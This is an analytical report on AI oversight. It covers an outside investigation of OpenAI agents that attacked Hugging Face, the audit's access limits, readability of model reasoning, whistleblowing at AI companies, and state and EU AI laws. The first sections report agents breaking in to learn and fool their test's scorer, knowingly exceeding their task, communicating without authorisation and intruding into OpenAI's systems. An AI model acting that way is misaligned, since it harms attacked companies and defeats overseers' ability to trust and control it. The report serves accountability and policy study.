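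The transcripts gave rough start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these times with the time and computing power available. The researchers estimated them from dates in the text and checked their method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions. Even so, their estimates placed one event before the message board existed, which they said was probably an error. A drug laboratory that kept test records without times would be breaking FDA rules. Investigators of an incident in which hundreds of agents copied ideas from one another need times to establish which agent acted first and whether staff could have stepped in.

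The amount of text was an even bigger obstacle. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. A transcript of 3 million tokens has about 2.25 million words, which would take a person 150 hours to read at 250 words a minute. At that length, 1,300 transcripts would take nearly 100 working years. The researchers therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI supplied free.

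These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, such as inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. In one case, their summary did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was plainly malicious. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled them. It would be safer to have another developer's model repeat part of the analysis, but OpenAI would then have to let a competitor's model read its confidential transcripts.

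### Who set the terms

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises a list METR had published of what independent investigators of such incidents would need. The researchers got some of what was on the list.

| Access METR had called for | Access the researchers had |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
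| Complete transcripts, or the test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, without times for individual actions |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers in some depth |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the agreed questions did not cover training |

OpenAI had encrypted the main research model and said that even its own researchers could not use it. Restricting access was prudent because the model had just helped to attack another company, but it also prevented outsiders from testing whether the model would do the same or something worse in slightly different conditions. Because OpenAI kept the model, it could still allow supervised tests later.

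OpenAI also chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from its last week. That period excluded the first message boards in May and the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The seven agreed questions were all about the models and the test. They did not cover why staff had let the run continue on 27 June, or how good the company's safeguards and its own investigation were, so the public has only OpenAI's account of those matters. The company searched old training records itself and reported that serious unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply during one of the main model's training runs. The outside researchers did not check that finding.

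Before publication, OpenAI could remove any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It limited verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning to 30, while the private version of the report had more than 100. As a safeguard, the researchers could state publicly whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description of it. They said it had not, except where the report noted otherwise.

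Wijk and colleagues called the exercise "an excellent precedent". OpenAI had brought outsiders in while its own inquiry was still under way, shared unredacted transcripts, and twice invited the researchers back to fix gaps they had pointed out. METR took no payment beyond the computing credits. The researchers also acknowledged that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this had influenced judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. Any assessor who depends on a company's goodwill for access faces the same pressure.

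Others saw the limits as more serious. Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman in September, citing a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms of the audit. Blumenthal (2026) also cited nearly 20,000 posts, apparently by OpenAI agents, that outside researchers had found on an abandoned German website. He asked whether METR and Redwood had received any data about that site, and whether OpenAI had refused them anything. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report left out the instructions it had given the agents and contained no code or real messages from the board. Hugging Face's report on the same attack included code and evidence from its systems.

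Both views are reasonable. The investigation established far more about the agents than OpenAI's report alone would have, and the second and third visits show that the company was willing to let its first selection of data be proved inadequate. But the precedent is for studying the behaviour of models with the company's consent, and it does little to help establish which employees saw a warning and what they did about it. The lawsuits against OpenAI produced that kind of evidence about the events of 2023 because a court could compel people to answer.

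### If a model's reasoning becomes harder to read

Blumenthal also asked whether changes in OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, would affect "oversight and record-keeping". Many models write out their reasoning as text before they act, and the transcripts from July included this text. His letter mentions "recurrent depth", a design in which a model repeats its calculations through the same layers several times before producing the next piece of text. More of the reasoning can then happen in calculations that are never written out as words. According to Blumenthal, OpenAI had described Astra as "less monitorable".

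The July investigation suggests what outsiders could lose. From the agents' reasoning and messages, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Early accounts had assumed that the agents wanted to steal the test answers, and the break-in itself might have looked much the same either way. The reasoning also showed that agents had recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and had joined in regardless. A developer needs to know this to choose a remedy, because better instructions will do little to stop a model from breaking rules it already understands.

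A model's written reasoning is an incomplete record, since the model can leave things out or give a misleading account of why it acted. But it is much easier to use than the model's internal numbers. A company could store those numbers, but if each step used 10,000 numbers of two bytes each, they would take up 20,000 bytes per token, compared with about four bytes for the text. Nobody can yet reliably translate them into an account of what the model was trying to do. Without written reasoning, logs of commands and messages would still show what the agents did, but investigators would have to infer much more about why.

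## How AI company staff have raised concerns

Employees can often explain decisions that can't be understood from a company's logs alone. But many employees who left OpenAI before mid-2024 had promised never to criticise the company.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives and from saying that the agreement existed. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI insiders warn of 'human extinction' risk from AI systems* recounts that anyone who refused could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Companies that want a promise of this kind often offer departing staff extra pay instead.

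The restriction went beyond trade secrets to cover criticism based on facts the public already knew (Bullock and Arnold, 2025, *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*).

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement. The New York Times later reported that his stake was worth about $1.7 million, most of what he owned. Because he had not signed, he could say publicly that he had lost confidence in OpenAI to behave responsibly, and he could confirm to others what refusing might cost.

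On 18 May Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, and that he had not known about the clause. Vox then published company documents that allowed OpenAI to take back vested equity and carried Altman's signature. Within days OpenAI apologised, promised not to cancel anyone's vested equity and released most former staff from the ban on criticism. Bullock and Arnold point out that this promise did not change the law, so another developer could still offer its staff a similar contract.

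### The Right to Warn letter and the SEC complaint

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Kokotajlo was among them. They asked AI companies to do four things:

1. Stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and stop using vested equity to punish such criticism.
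2. Set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. Let staff raise concerns openly, including with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. Not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The letter argued that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while "many of the risks we are concerned about are not yet regulated".

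The fourth request is the hardest for a company to accept, because the employee would decide when the other routes had failed and which secrets the public needed to know, and a mistake could help a competitor or an attacker. The signatories partly addressed this objection by accepting that once an adequate anonymous process existed, staff should use it first. The EU Whistleblower Directive already protects some disclosures to the press on similar terms.

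In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they said the company's employment, severance and nondisclosure agreements could have led to penalties for workers who took concerns to federal regulators. The agreements also allegedly made staff waive their right to a whistleblower reward. If so, the agreements probably broke Rule 21F-17, which prohibits impeding reports to the SEC. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that OpenAI denied ever trying to bar disclosures to regulators. The SEC does not appear to have announced a case over the agreements.

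### What the companies' reporting policies cover

In October 2024 OpenAI became the first frontier developer to publish its internal whistleblowing policy, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people inside AI companies. In January 2026 OpenAI replaced the three-page original with a 13-page version, *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), which is compared below.

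Anthropic has published a narrower policy. It covers breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of public commitments about the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. AIWI stresses that other misconduct falls under internal policies that Anthropic has not released. Anthropic also described some of its protections in a survey for *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), a comparison by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

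| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services | Employees and directors, and apparently research partners and outside evaluators |
| Subjects | Misconduct of any kind, and any good-faith concern that the company's AI could cause harm | Suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy |
| Anonymity | A hotline through which the compliance team can question a reporter without learning who it is | Anonymous reports through a system run by NAVEX |
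| Route to the board | The compliance team may pass a safety concern to the board's Safety and Security Committee | The 2024 scaling policy promised directors regular updates, and a direct route for reports about the officer in charge |
| Outside reporting | Staff may go to a government authority without telling the company | The survey answers describe protection for external reporting |

Suppose the engineer with the failed safety test works at OpenAI and reports it as an "AI Safety Concern" two weeks before the launch. The compliance team, with technical experts, would check whether the right people were making the decision with enough information. Under the policy, this is not a formal investigation. OpenAI promises to acknowledge reports of misconduct within two business days and give an update within 30, but it sets no deadline for safety concerns, so the engineer could get an answer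 after the launch. If someone had intentionally broken an OpenAI safety policy, the case would count as misconduct, and the engineer would get both the deadlines and an investigator. An employee who doesn't know this could easily report misconduct as a safety concern.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judged OpenAI's new policy the most comprehensive from any frontier developer, and found that it wholly or partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. But the policy gives staff no right of appeal and no way to take a concern directly to the board's safety committee. AIWI also doubts that employees could enforce the policy's promise not to retaliate, beyond the protections they already have by statute. US technology companies usually employ people "at will", which means they can dismiss someone without giving a reason.

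AIWI reported in January 2026 that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published no whistleblowing policy. An undated table in AIWI's *AI Companies* also lists the French developer Mistral as having published none. These companies say they have policies, so their staff may be better protected than outsiders can tell. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), xAI confirmed that it had a non-public policy, while the Chinese developer Z.ai declined to answer. AIWI found no major AI company that published results, such as how many reports it received or how many whistleblowers later left the company.

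Publishing a policy also helps only if employees read it. AIWI interviewed current and former insiders and found that many did not know or understand their company's system. One said it felt uncomfortable even to ask. Another said managers would automatically learn that someone had taken training on whistleblowing, a problem a company could easily fix by training everyone. People who agree to talk to a whistleblower charity may be more distrustful than their colleagues.

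### Outside help, and an invitation from New York

AIWI, founded in 2024 and hosted by a German whistleblower charity, recommends that insiders see an independent lawyer before they report anything serious, even internally. It offers them grants towards their legal defence and puts them in touch with lawyers who work for free. Psst.org, a US non-profit, also supports whistleblowers in the technology industry.

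AIWI's Third Opinion service is for employees who are unsure whether a finding is alarming. It lets them put questions anonymously to independent experts without revealing confidential information. An engineer could ask how worrying a certain kind of test failure is before risking a job over it. But the expert's answer can only be as specific as the question, and there are so few frontier developers that a detailed question might identify the company.

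Clark (2026), in *New York wants AI whistleblowers to reach out*, reported on 17 September that New York State was soliciting complaints from employees of AI companies that might be breaking state law. In New York City, Council Speaker Julie Menin urged AI whistleblowers to testify at a hearing on 5 October. She also sponsored a bill to give them a share of any fines resulting from their reports, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

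A public hearing suits former employees better than current ones. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were all due to send representatives to this hearing, so any current employee of theirs who testified would have done so in front of their employer. The Straits Times named three insiders as expected witnesses, all former employees: Kokotajlo, Alex Turner from Google DeepMind, and Jacob Coxon from Anthropic.

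### Jacob Coxon's public warning

Coxon resigned in September after four months as a researcher at Anthropic, giving up his equity. On 8 September he warned on X that AI's developers think it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade. Some people still working at Anthropic, including the researchers Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly agreed. Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* that dozens of members of Congress then called for urgent action. Republican leaders, who controlled both chambers, showed no sign of treating the issue as urgent, and one senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong."

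Coxon's warning was about what AI researchers believe, so his colleagues could confirm it by stating their own views. That made it hard for Anthropic to dismiss the warning as one man's misunderstanding. He also needed no confidential documents to give it, which left the company no obvious leak to investigate. In the terms used earlier, he was more a public critic than a whistleblower, because he did not have to reveal a hidden act by his employer.

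For the same reason, investigators had little to follow up. Coxon's statement named no test, date or log that an agency could ask about, and a researcher's sincere belief about extinction is not evidence that a company broke a rule. The statement could persuade legislators to write new rules, but an official enforcing an existing rule would find the engineer's failed test far more useful.

Staff have also issued warnings as a group. In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for slower development of the most advanced systems so that safety work could catch up. Of the signatories, 394 worked at OpenAI, according to a count by three former colleagues. A company would find it difficult to punish so many people at once, but a letter signed by hundreds is unlikely to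 contain details that only a few of them know.

### The dismissal of three OpenAI researchers

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the Wall Street Journal first reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, who had allegedly given confidential information to an outside AI safety group. The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees on 8 October, and the company answered the next day.

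OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company also said that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). It released an internal memo in which an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." In the memo, the leader strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter, which included giving outside auditors a place inside the company. In these statements, OpenAI did not identify the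 policies, the information or the people who received it.

The researchers gave a separate account of each case.

- Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR, gave no examples and put nothing in writing. The letter says that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation as it went along, and that he made every effort to follow the ones that existed.
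- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. He wrote that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as a suggestion that he had leaked intellectual property. He denies it. According to the letter, he coordinated the work with directors and senior executives, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
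- Wang wrote that OpenAI fired her over access to an executive's email. The letter says that she had been given this access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. The executive's emails appeared in her own inbox with nothing to mark them. She opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni also deny being the source of a news article about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They had heard rumours about a shared board memo, but say OpenAI never raised it with them. Balesni called the stated reasons for the dismissals a pretext.

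Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed three people who worked on safety and that dealing with METR was part of Korbak's job. The researchers also acknowledge that Wang opened an email that was not meant for her and that Balesni shared documents outside the company. The two sides disagree about whether those acts broke the rules, whether the rules were clear, and whether OpenAI's stated reason for the dismissals was the real one. Both may be partly right about how clear the rules were, since a company can have a clear general ban on sharing secrets but no settled procedure for an unprecedented investigation.

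Existing records could probably settle much of the dispute. The IT department's files should show whether Wang asked to lose her access, and the executive's inbox should contain her message. Dated copies of the policies would show which rules applied in August, and Balesni's messages to his managers would show what they knew. OpenAI holds nearly all of these records, and the researchers would probably have to sue to get them. News outlets do not appear to have reported a lawsuit or agency complaint by early December 2026, although an agency complaint could be confidential. After such a public accusation, OpenAI has good reason to expect litigation, so it should already have stopped deleting relevant records.

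According to the letter, the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure this fear, but it would not depend on who is right about the dismissals. Employees who don't know which act got a colleague dismissed are likely to avoid anything that resembles it.

### When may staff talk to an outside assessor?

The dismissals exposed a gap in the rules. A company may invite an external assessor and want its staff to speak frankly, but it may also fire employees for saying too much. The same conversation could be authorised work, a protected disclosure or a breach of confidence, depending on details the employee may not know.

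If a company asks an assessor to review all its safety tests and makes an engineer the contact, giving the assessor a failed test result is part of the engineer's ordinary work. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that the company's assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, so information given to them should also stay confidential.

Suppose the assessor's agreement covers only one training run, and the engineer mentions the failed test because it seems relevant. The assessor's promise of secrecy does not authorise the engineer to share the result. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* counts "unauthorized disclosure to third parties" as misconduct. It protects reports to outside authorities, which it defines as government agencies, legislatures and similar bodies, but does not mention assessors. California's SB 53 does not list assessors among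 the protected recipients either. The engineer could therefore lose their job for telling an assessor with the expertise to understand the test, but be protected for reporting the same result to an official who might not understand it. The Right to Warn letter's second request, for a way to raise concerns with an independent organisation, would have narrowed this gap.

The assessor may not be free to pass the warning on. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 forbid assessors to disclose the company's confidential information. One excerpt makes an exception for disclosures required by law or court order, but none mentions voluntary reports to a regulator. Courts are usually reluctant to enforce secrecy against people who report crimes, but that would not help the assessor if the dangerous test result involved no crime.

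Many conversations fall between these two cases because investigators discover what they need as they work. The METR and Redwood researchers, for example, had to keep asking for more data. An employee who answers such requests has to judge, sometimes within hours, how far the original permission extends. Only the company can say in advance where the limits are, and it has good reason to set them, since its files may contain trade secrets or working attack methods and some assessors also work with its competitors.

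OpenAI has since set some limits in writing. On 12 September Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access", which Korbak called "an awkward overpromise". On 16 November the company announced pilot agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's agreement lets its assessors talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved beforehand. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more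 people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). This guards against publishing a rumour as a finding. It also lets OpenAI keep an employee's account out of a report when no document supports it, which is when that account would matter most.

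Another of the four, the non-profit research lab Transluce, can report to OpenAI's board without going through its managers. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that it will give its complete, unredacted findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee and can take disputes there directly. Directors could therefore read evidence that OpenAI had removed from the public version.

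Employees on an approved list can talk to assessors more safely because they have evidence that the company wanted them to talk. Apollo's rules prevent anyone else from warning an assessor privately. If an engineer who is not on the list approaches an assessor about a failed test, the assessor must bring in OpenAI before hearing the details.

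## What current AI laws require

An engineer who cannot speak freely to an outside assessor may still be able to report concerns to a government. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI developers since 2025, and the European Union has started to apply its AI Act to these companies. These laws require companies to publish or submit documents about their most serious risks. They do much less to make companies keep the records behind those documents, and they differ widely in which whistleblowers they protect.

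| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB 315 | EU: AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Code from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Training threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same as California | Same as California | 10²⁵ operations |
| What companies must keep | Text they redact from published documents, for 5 years | Same as California | Same, plus each audit report while a model is deployed and 5 years more | Incident files for at least 5 years; a description of tests and results for 10 |
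| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Who has AI-specific protection | Employees who handle the risk of critical incidents | Nobody, but a general state law applies | Same as California, plus any employee who reports a breach of the act | People who work for companies that signed the code |
| Protected recipients | Attorney General, federal authorities, certain people in the company | Supervisors and public bodies, under the general law | California's list, plus the state emergency agency | Competent authorities, such as the EU's AI Office |
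| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York and Illinois took most of their wording from California, including the definitions of "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". All three states place duties on both, but only large frontier developers face the fines in the table.

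### The documents SB 53 requires

Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a large frontier developer must publish a "frontier AI framework", which describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks, and must then follow it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways:

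- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

When the company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from models it uses internally. These reports help because officials cannot ask about internal systems they don't know exist. However, the company writes the summary, and the statute gives the office no express power to demand the tests behind it.

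SB 53 does not require a company to keep test logs, transcripts, staff messages or records of release decisions. Its only retention rule concerns redactions. A company may remove trade secrets and other sensitive material from a published document, but must keep the unredacted information for five years. This would include a failing test result that the company put in its report and then redacted. The rule does not cover a result the company never mentioned, so the company can delete it. The section on penalties does not list failure to keep redacted text.

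A company could bind itself to do more than SB 53 requires. Because it must follow its own framework, a promise there to keep evaluation logs for five years would be enforceable, with a fine of up to $1 million for breaking it. But the company can withdraw the promise by publishing the change and a justification within 30 days.

The duty to report incidents is also narrow. Three of the four kinds of "critical safety incident" require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is not known to have injured anyone, so it would have to be the fourth kind. OpenAI could argue that the exception for tests applies because the agents were exploiting software during a test of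 exploitation. An official could answer that the test was not designed to make them evade OpenAI's own controls. The developer is the first to judge whether an incident must be reported, so an official who never receives a report may not know that there was anything to dispute.

It can be hard to tell which companies SB 53 covers because the law doesn't require them to publish how much computing power they use. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found that, as of 26 January 2026, OpenAI and xAI were the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI the only large one. The number has probably grown since.

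### Who may report under SB 53

SB 53 protects safety staff, whom it calls "covered employees", when they report a danger from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. The Institute for Law & AI points out that nobody yet knows who counts as a covered employee. The definition could include everyone who works on information security, since stolen model weights can lead to a critical incident, or only a small safety team, and a court may have to decide which.

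An older law, Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, protects other employees. It covers any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of law to a government agency, or to someone in the company with authority over them or the power to investigate. Those violations now include breaches of SB 53. A product designer who sees the company publish a misleading safety summary is therefore protected when reporting it, but Section 1102.5 doesn't cover a report about a dangerous model if the designer sees no breach of any rule.

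The engineer whose model gave detailed help with an attack is probably a covered employee, but the grounds for protection depend on the kind of attack. Expert-level help with a biological weapon could count as a catastrophic risk. Help with a human-directed cyberattack would not, however large the attack, because the definition covers only cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight. In that case, the engineer would need to show reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken SB 53, for instance by releasing the model in violation of its own framework.

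Large frontier developers must also give covered employees a reasonable way to report anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee every month on the investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, excluding any officer or director accused in the report. These rules prevent some of the failures at Boeing and Enron, where the people under suspicion or their close advisers handled the complaint. But an engineer who reports a concern two weeks before a model launches might not get the first update until after the launch.

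Under SB 53, anyone who reports in good faith can use the anonymous channel, but protection from retaliation requires "reasonable cause to believe". The law does not forbid companies from trying to identify who made a report. The Institute for Law & AI notes that an employee could use the channel properly, lose their anonymity and then find that they had too little evidence to qualify for protection.

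If a company retaliates, the employee has the same favourable burden of proof as under Sarbanes-Oxley and can recover legal fees. A judge can also issue a temporary order against the company, and must consider how the retaliation might frighten other covered employees. The order stays in force during an appeal, so it could help far more than damages that arrive years later. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, according to the Institute for Law & AI, which is trivial for a company with revenue above $500 million.

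SB 53 also bans contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports. A lifelong ban on criticism like the one OpenAI used until 2024 would be unlawful if it prevented a report to the Attorney General, but SB 53 does not prohibit contracts that only restrict public criticism. From January 2027 the Attorney General must publish an anonymised annual summary of the reports received from covered employees, which should give outsiders their first evidence of whether anyone uses the law.

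### Did late amendments protect too few people?

Legislators narrowed SB 53's definition of a covered employee late in the process. According to the San Francisco Public Press, amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 replaced dozens of lines of the bill. An earlier analysis published by the California Legislature had described protections for "employees and contractors of large developers". The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing on 11 September, lists the removal of contractors among changes made to address opposition. Legislators had also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

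Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the transparency law, told the San Francisco Public Press that he could not recall details of the late changes that removed some of its protections. The newspaper asked for records that might show who had influenced the changes and received only letters sent to committees, so the public has a poor record of how the changes came about.

Critics objected to both the people and the risks the law left out. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, which supports whistleblowers, told the newspaper that the narrower definition threatened accountability in an industry with little regulation. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show that a danger was large enough. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a risk of 49 deaths would fall below the threshold. It adds that frontier developers often use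 contractors to run safety evaluations and attack their models to find weaknesses, so excluding contractors leaves out people who are especially likely to see a failed test.

SB 53 protects covered employees who reasonably believe that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger. This protection can apply before anyone is hurt, so the newspaper's comparison table is wrong to list the law as giving no protection before harm occurs. Most other employees also have some protection, because they can report violations under Section 1102.5. The exclusion of contractors is harder to defend, because Section 1102.5 is also limited to employees.

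Sunny Gandhi, whose group Encode co-sponsored the bill, defended its narrow drafting to the San Francisco Public Press, arguing that protecting too many people would increase the number who might use the law unfairly against companies. Gandhi also said the sponsors took seriously developers' wish to protect their trade secrets. The Institute for Law & AI accepts that a small group of specialists should also produce better-informed reports. It is easier for a company to train 50 safety staff than 5,000 contractors to recognise a catastrophic risk.

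The argument that covering contractors would endanger company secrets is weaker than the one about quality. SB 53 protects reports only to government authorities and to people within the company, and it exempts covered employees' reports from California's public-records law. Covering contractors would have let more people with access to confidential information report to officials, but it would not have given them a right to publish anything. It would also have given more of them grounds to sue, which could expose a company's files in court. The legislature could have reduced these risks by covering only contractors who do safety work, the same limit it placed on employees.

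Luskin (2025) criticized SB 53 in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, but credited it with protecting internal reports and making companies tell staff about their rights. Companies must display those rights at work or send them to each covered employee every year. This should help the insiders who told AIWI that they did not understand their employer's reporting system.

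### What New York dropped from the RAISE Act

New York's RAISE Act originally had stronger record-keeping rules. The bill introduced in March 2025 would have made developers keep detailed testing records, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was introduced to New York*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a later version that required five years of safety documentation, access for officials to unredacted copies, and an annual independent audit.

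Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with legislators, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amendment replaced the original text with one modelled on California's SB 53. The San Francisco Public Press reported that OpenAI and Leading the Future, a political fund to which OpenAI's president had contributed, had lobbied Hochul to align the law with California's.

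The final text of the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) has no audit requirement or whistleblower section. Its only retention rule, the same as California's, is five years for redacted information. If a company leaves a test out of its published report, the act does not require it to keep the results.

New York improved on California in other ways. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The period can start when a company learns enough to reasonably believe that one has happened, so it cannot gain time by postponing a formal decision. Large developers must also register with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which will publish a list of them. The list should help outsiders see whom the law covers, although it depends on companies registering.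 The fine for failing to register is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

The new office can make rules to implement the act and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, such as asking for more information after an incident. The passage granting these powers does not mention retention periods, so a company might challenge a rule that required it to keep every evaluation log.

New York already has a broad whistleblower law for all industries, which makes the lack of a whistleblower section less important. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law protects people who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if the danger threatens fewer than 50 people. The New York State Department of Labor's *Notice of Employee Rights, Protections, and Obligations Under Labor Law Section 740* (2025) defines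 employees to include former staff and individual independent contractors who are not employers.

New York's Section 740 normally protects people who report to a public body only if they first tried to tell a supervisor and gave the company a reasonable chance to fix the problem. It makes exceptions, for instance when the person reasonably believes that telling the supervisor would lead to the destruction of evidence.

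### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 is the first US law to require large AI developers to hire outside auditors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). California and New York gave up such audits. The Illinois bill, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires annual audits starting in 2028.

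The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary to check whether the company complied with the act's rules on frameworks, published reports and truthful statements. Because a framework must cover how the company reviews risk assessments before a release, an auditor could compare the tests that staff ran with those that managers considered. No other US rule described here regularly gives an independent outsider access to a frontier developer's unpublished records. The audit need not cover whether the company reported incidents on time or ran its anonymous channel properly, because those duties appear in other sections of the act.

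The company chooses and pays its auditor, as Enron did with Arthur Andersen. The act bars the company and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and it bars fees that depend on the audit's result. An auditor that wants to be hired again the next year may still hesitate to write a damning report.

The developer can also stop an auditor from taking notes or from copying, keeping or removing documents, and can require the auditor to work on its premises. These restrictions may prevent leaks of model weights or attack methods, but they may also leave the auditor with little evidence to support the report. Auditors of public companies, by contrast, must keep their working papers.

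Illinois requires the developer to keep the full audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years after that. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and it can also redact the version that state officials request. The law does not require it to keep the underlying files until the auditor arrives. If a developer deletes staff chats after 90 days, about three-quarters of the year's messages will be gone by the time of an annual audit, unless the developer saves them for the auditor.

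Illinois's SB 315 copies California's protection for covered employees and its anonymous channel, and adds Illinois's emergency agency to the list of recipients for reports. It also amends the state's general Whistleblower Act to protect any employee who discloses a violation of SB 315 in good faith. The new clause does not name a recipient, so a court might read it to cover disclosures to journalists, although the general act's other clauses mostly concern reports to officials or within a company.

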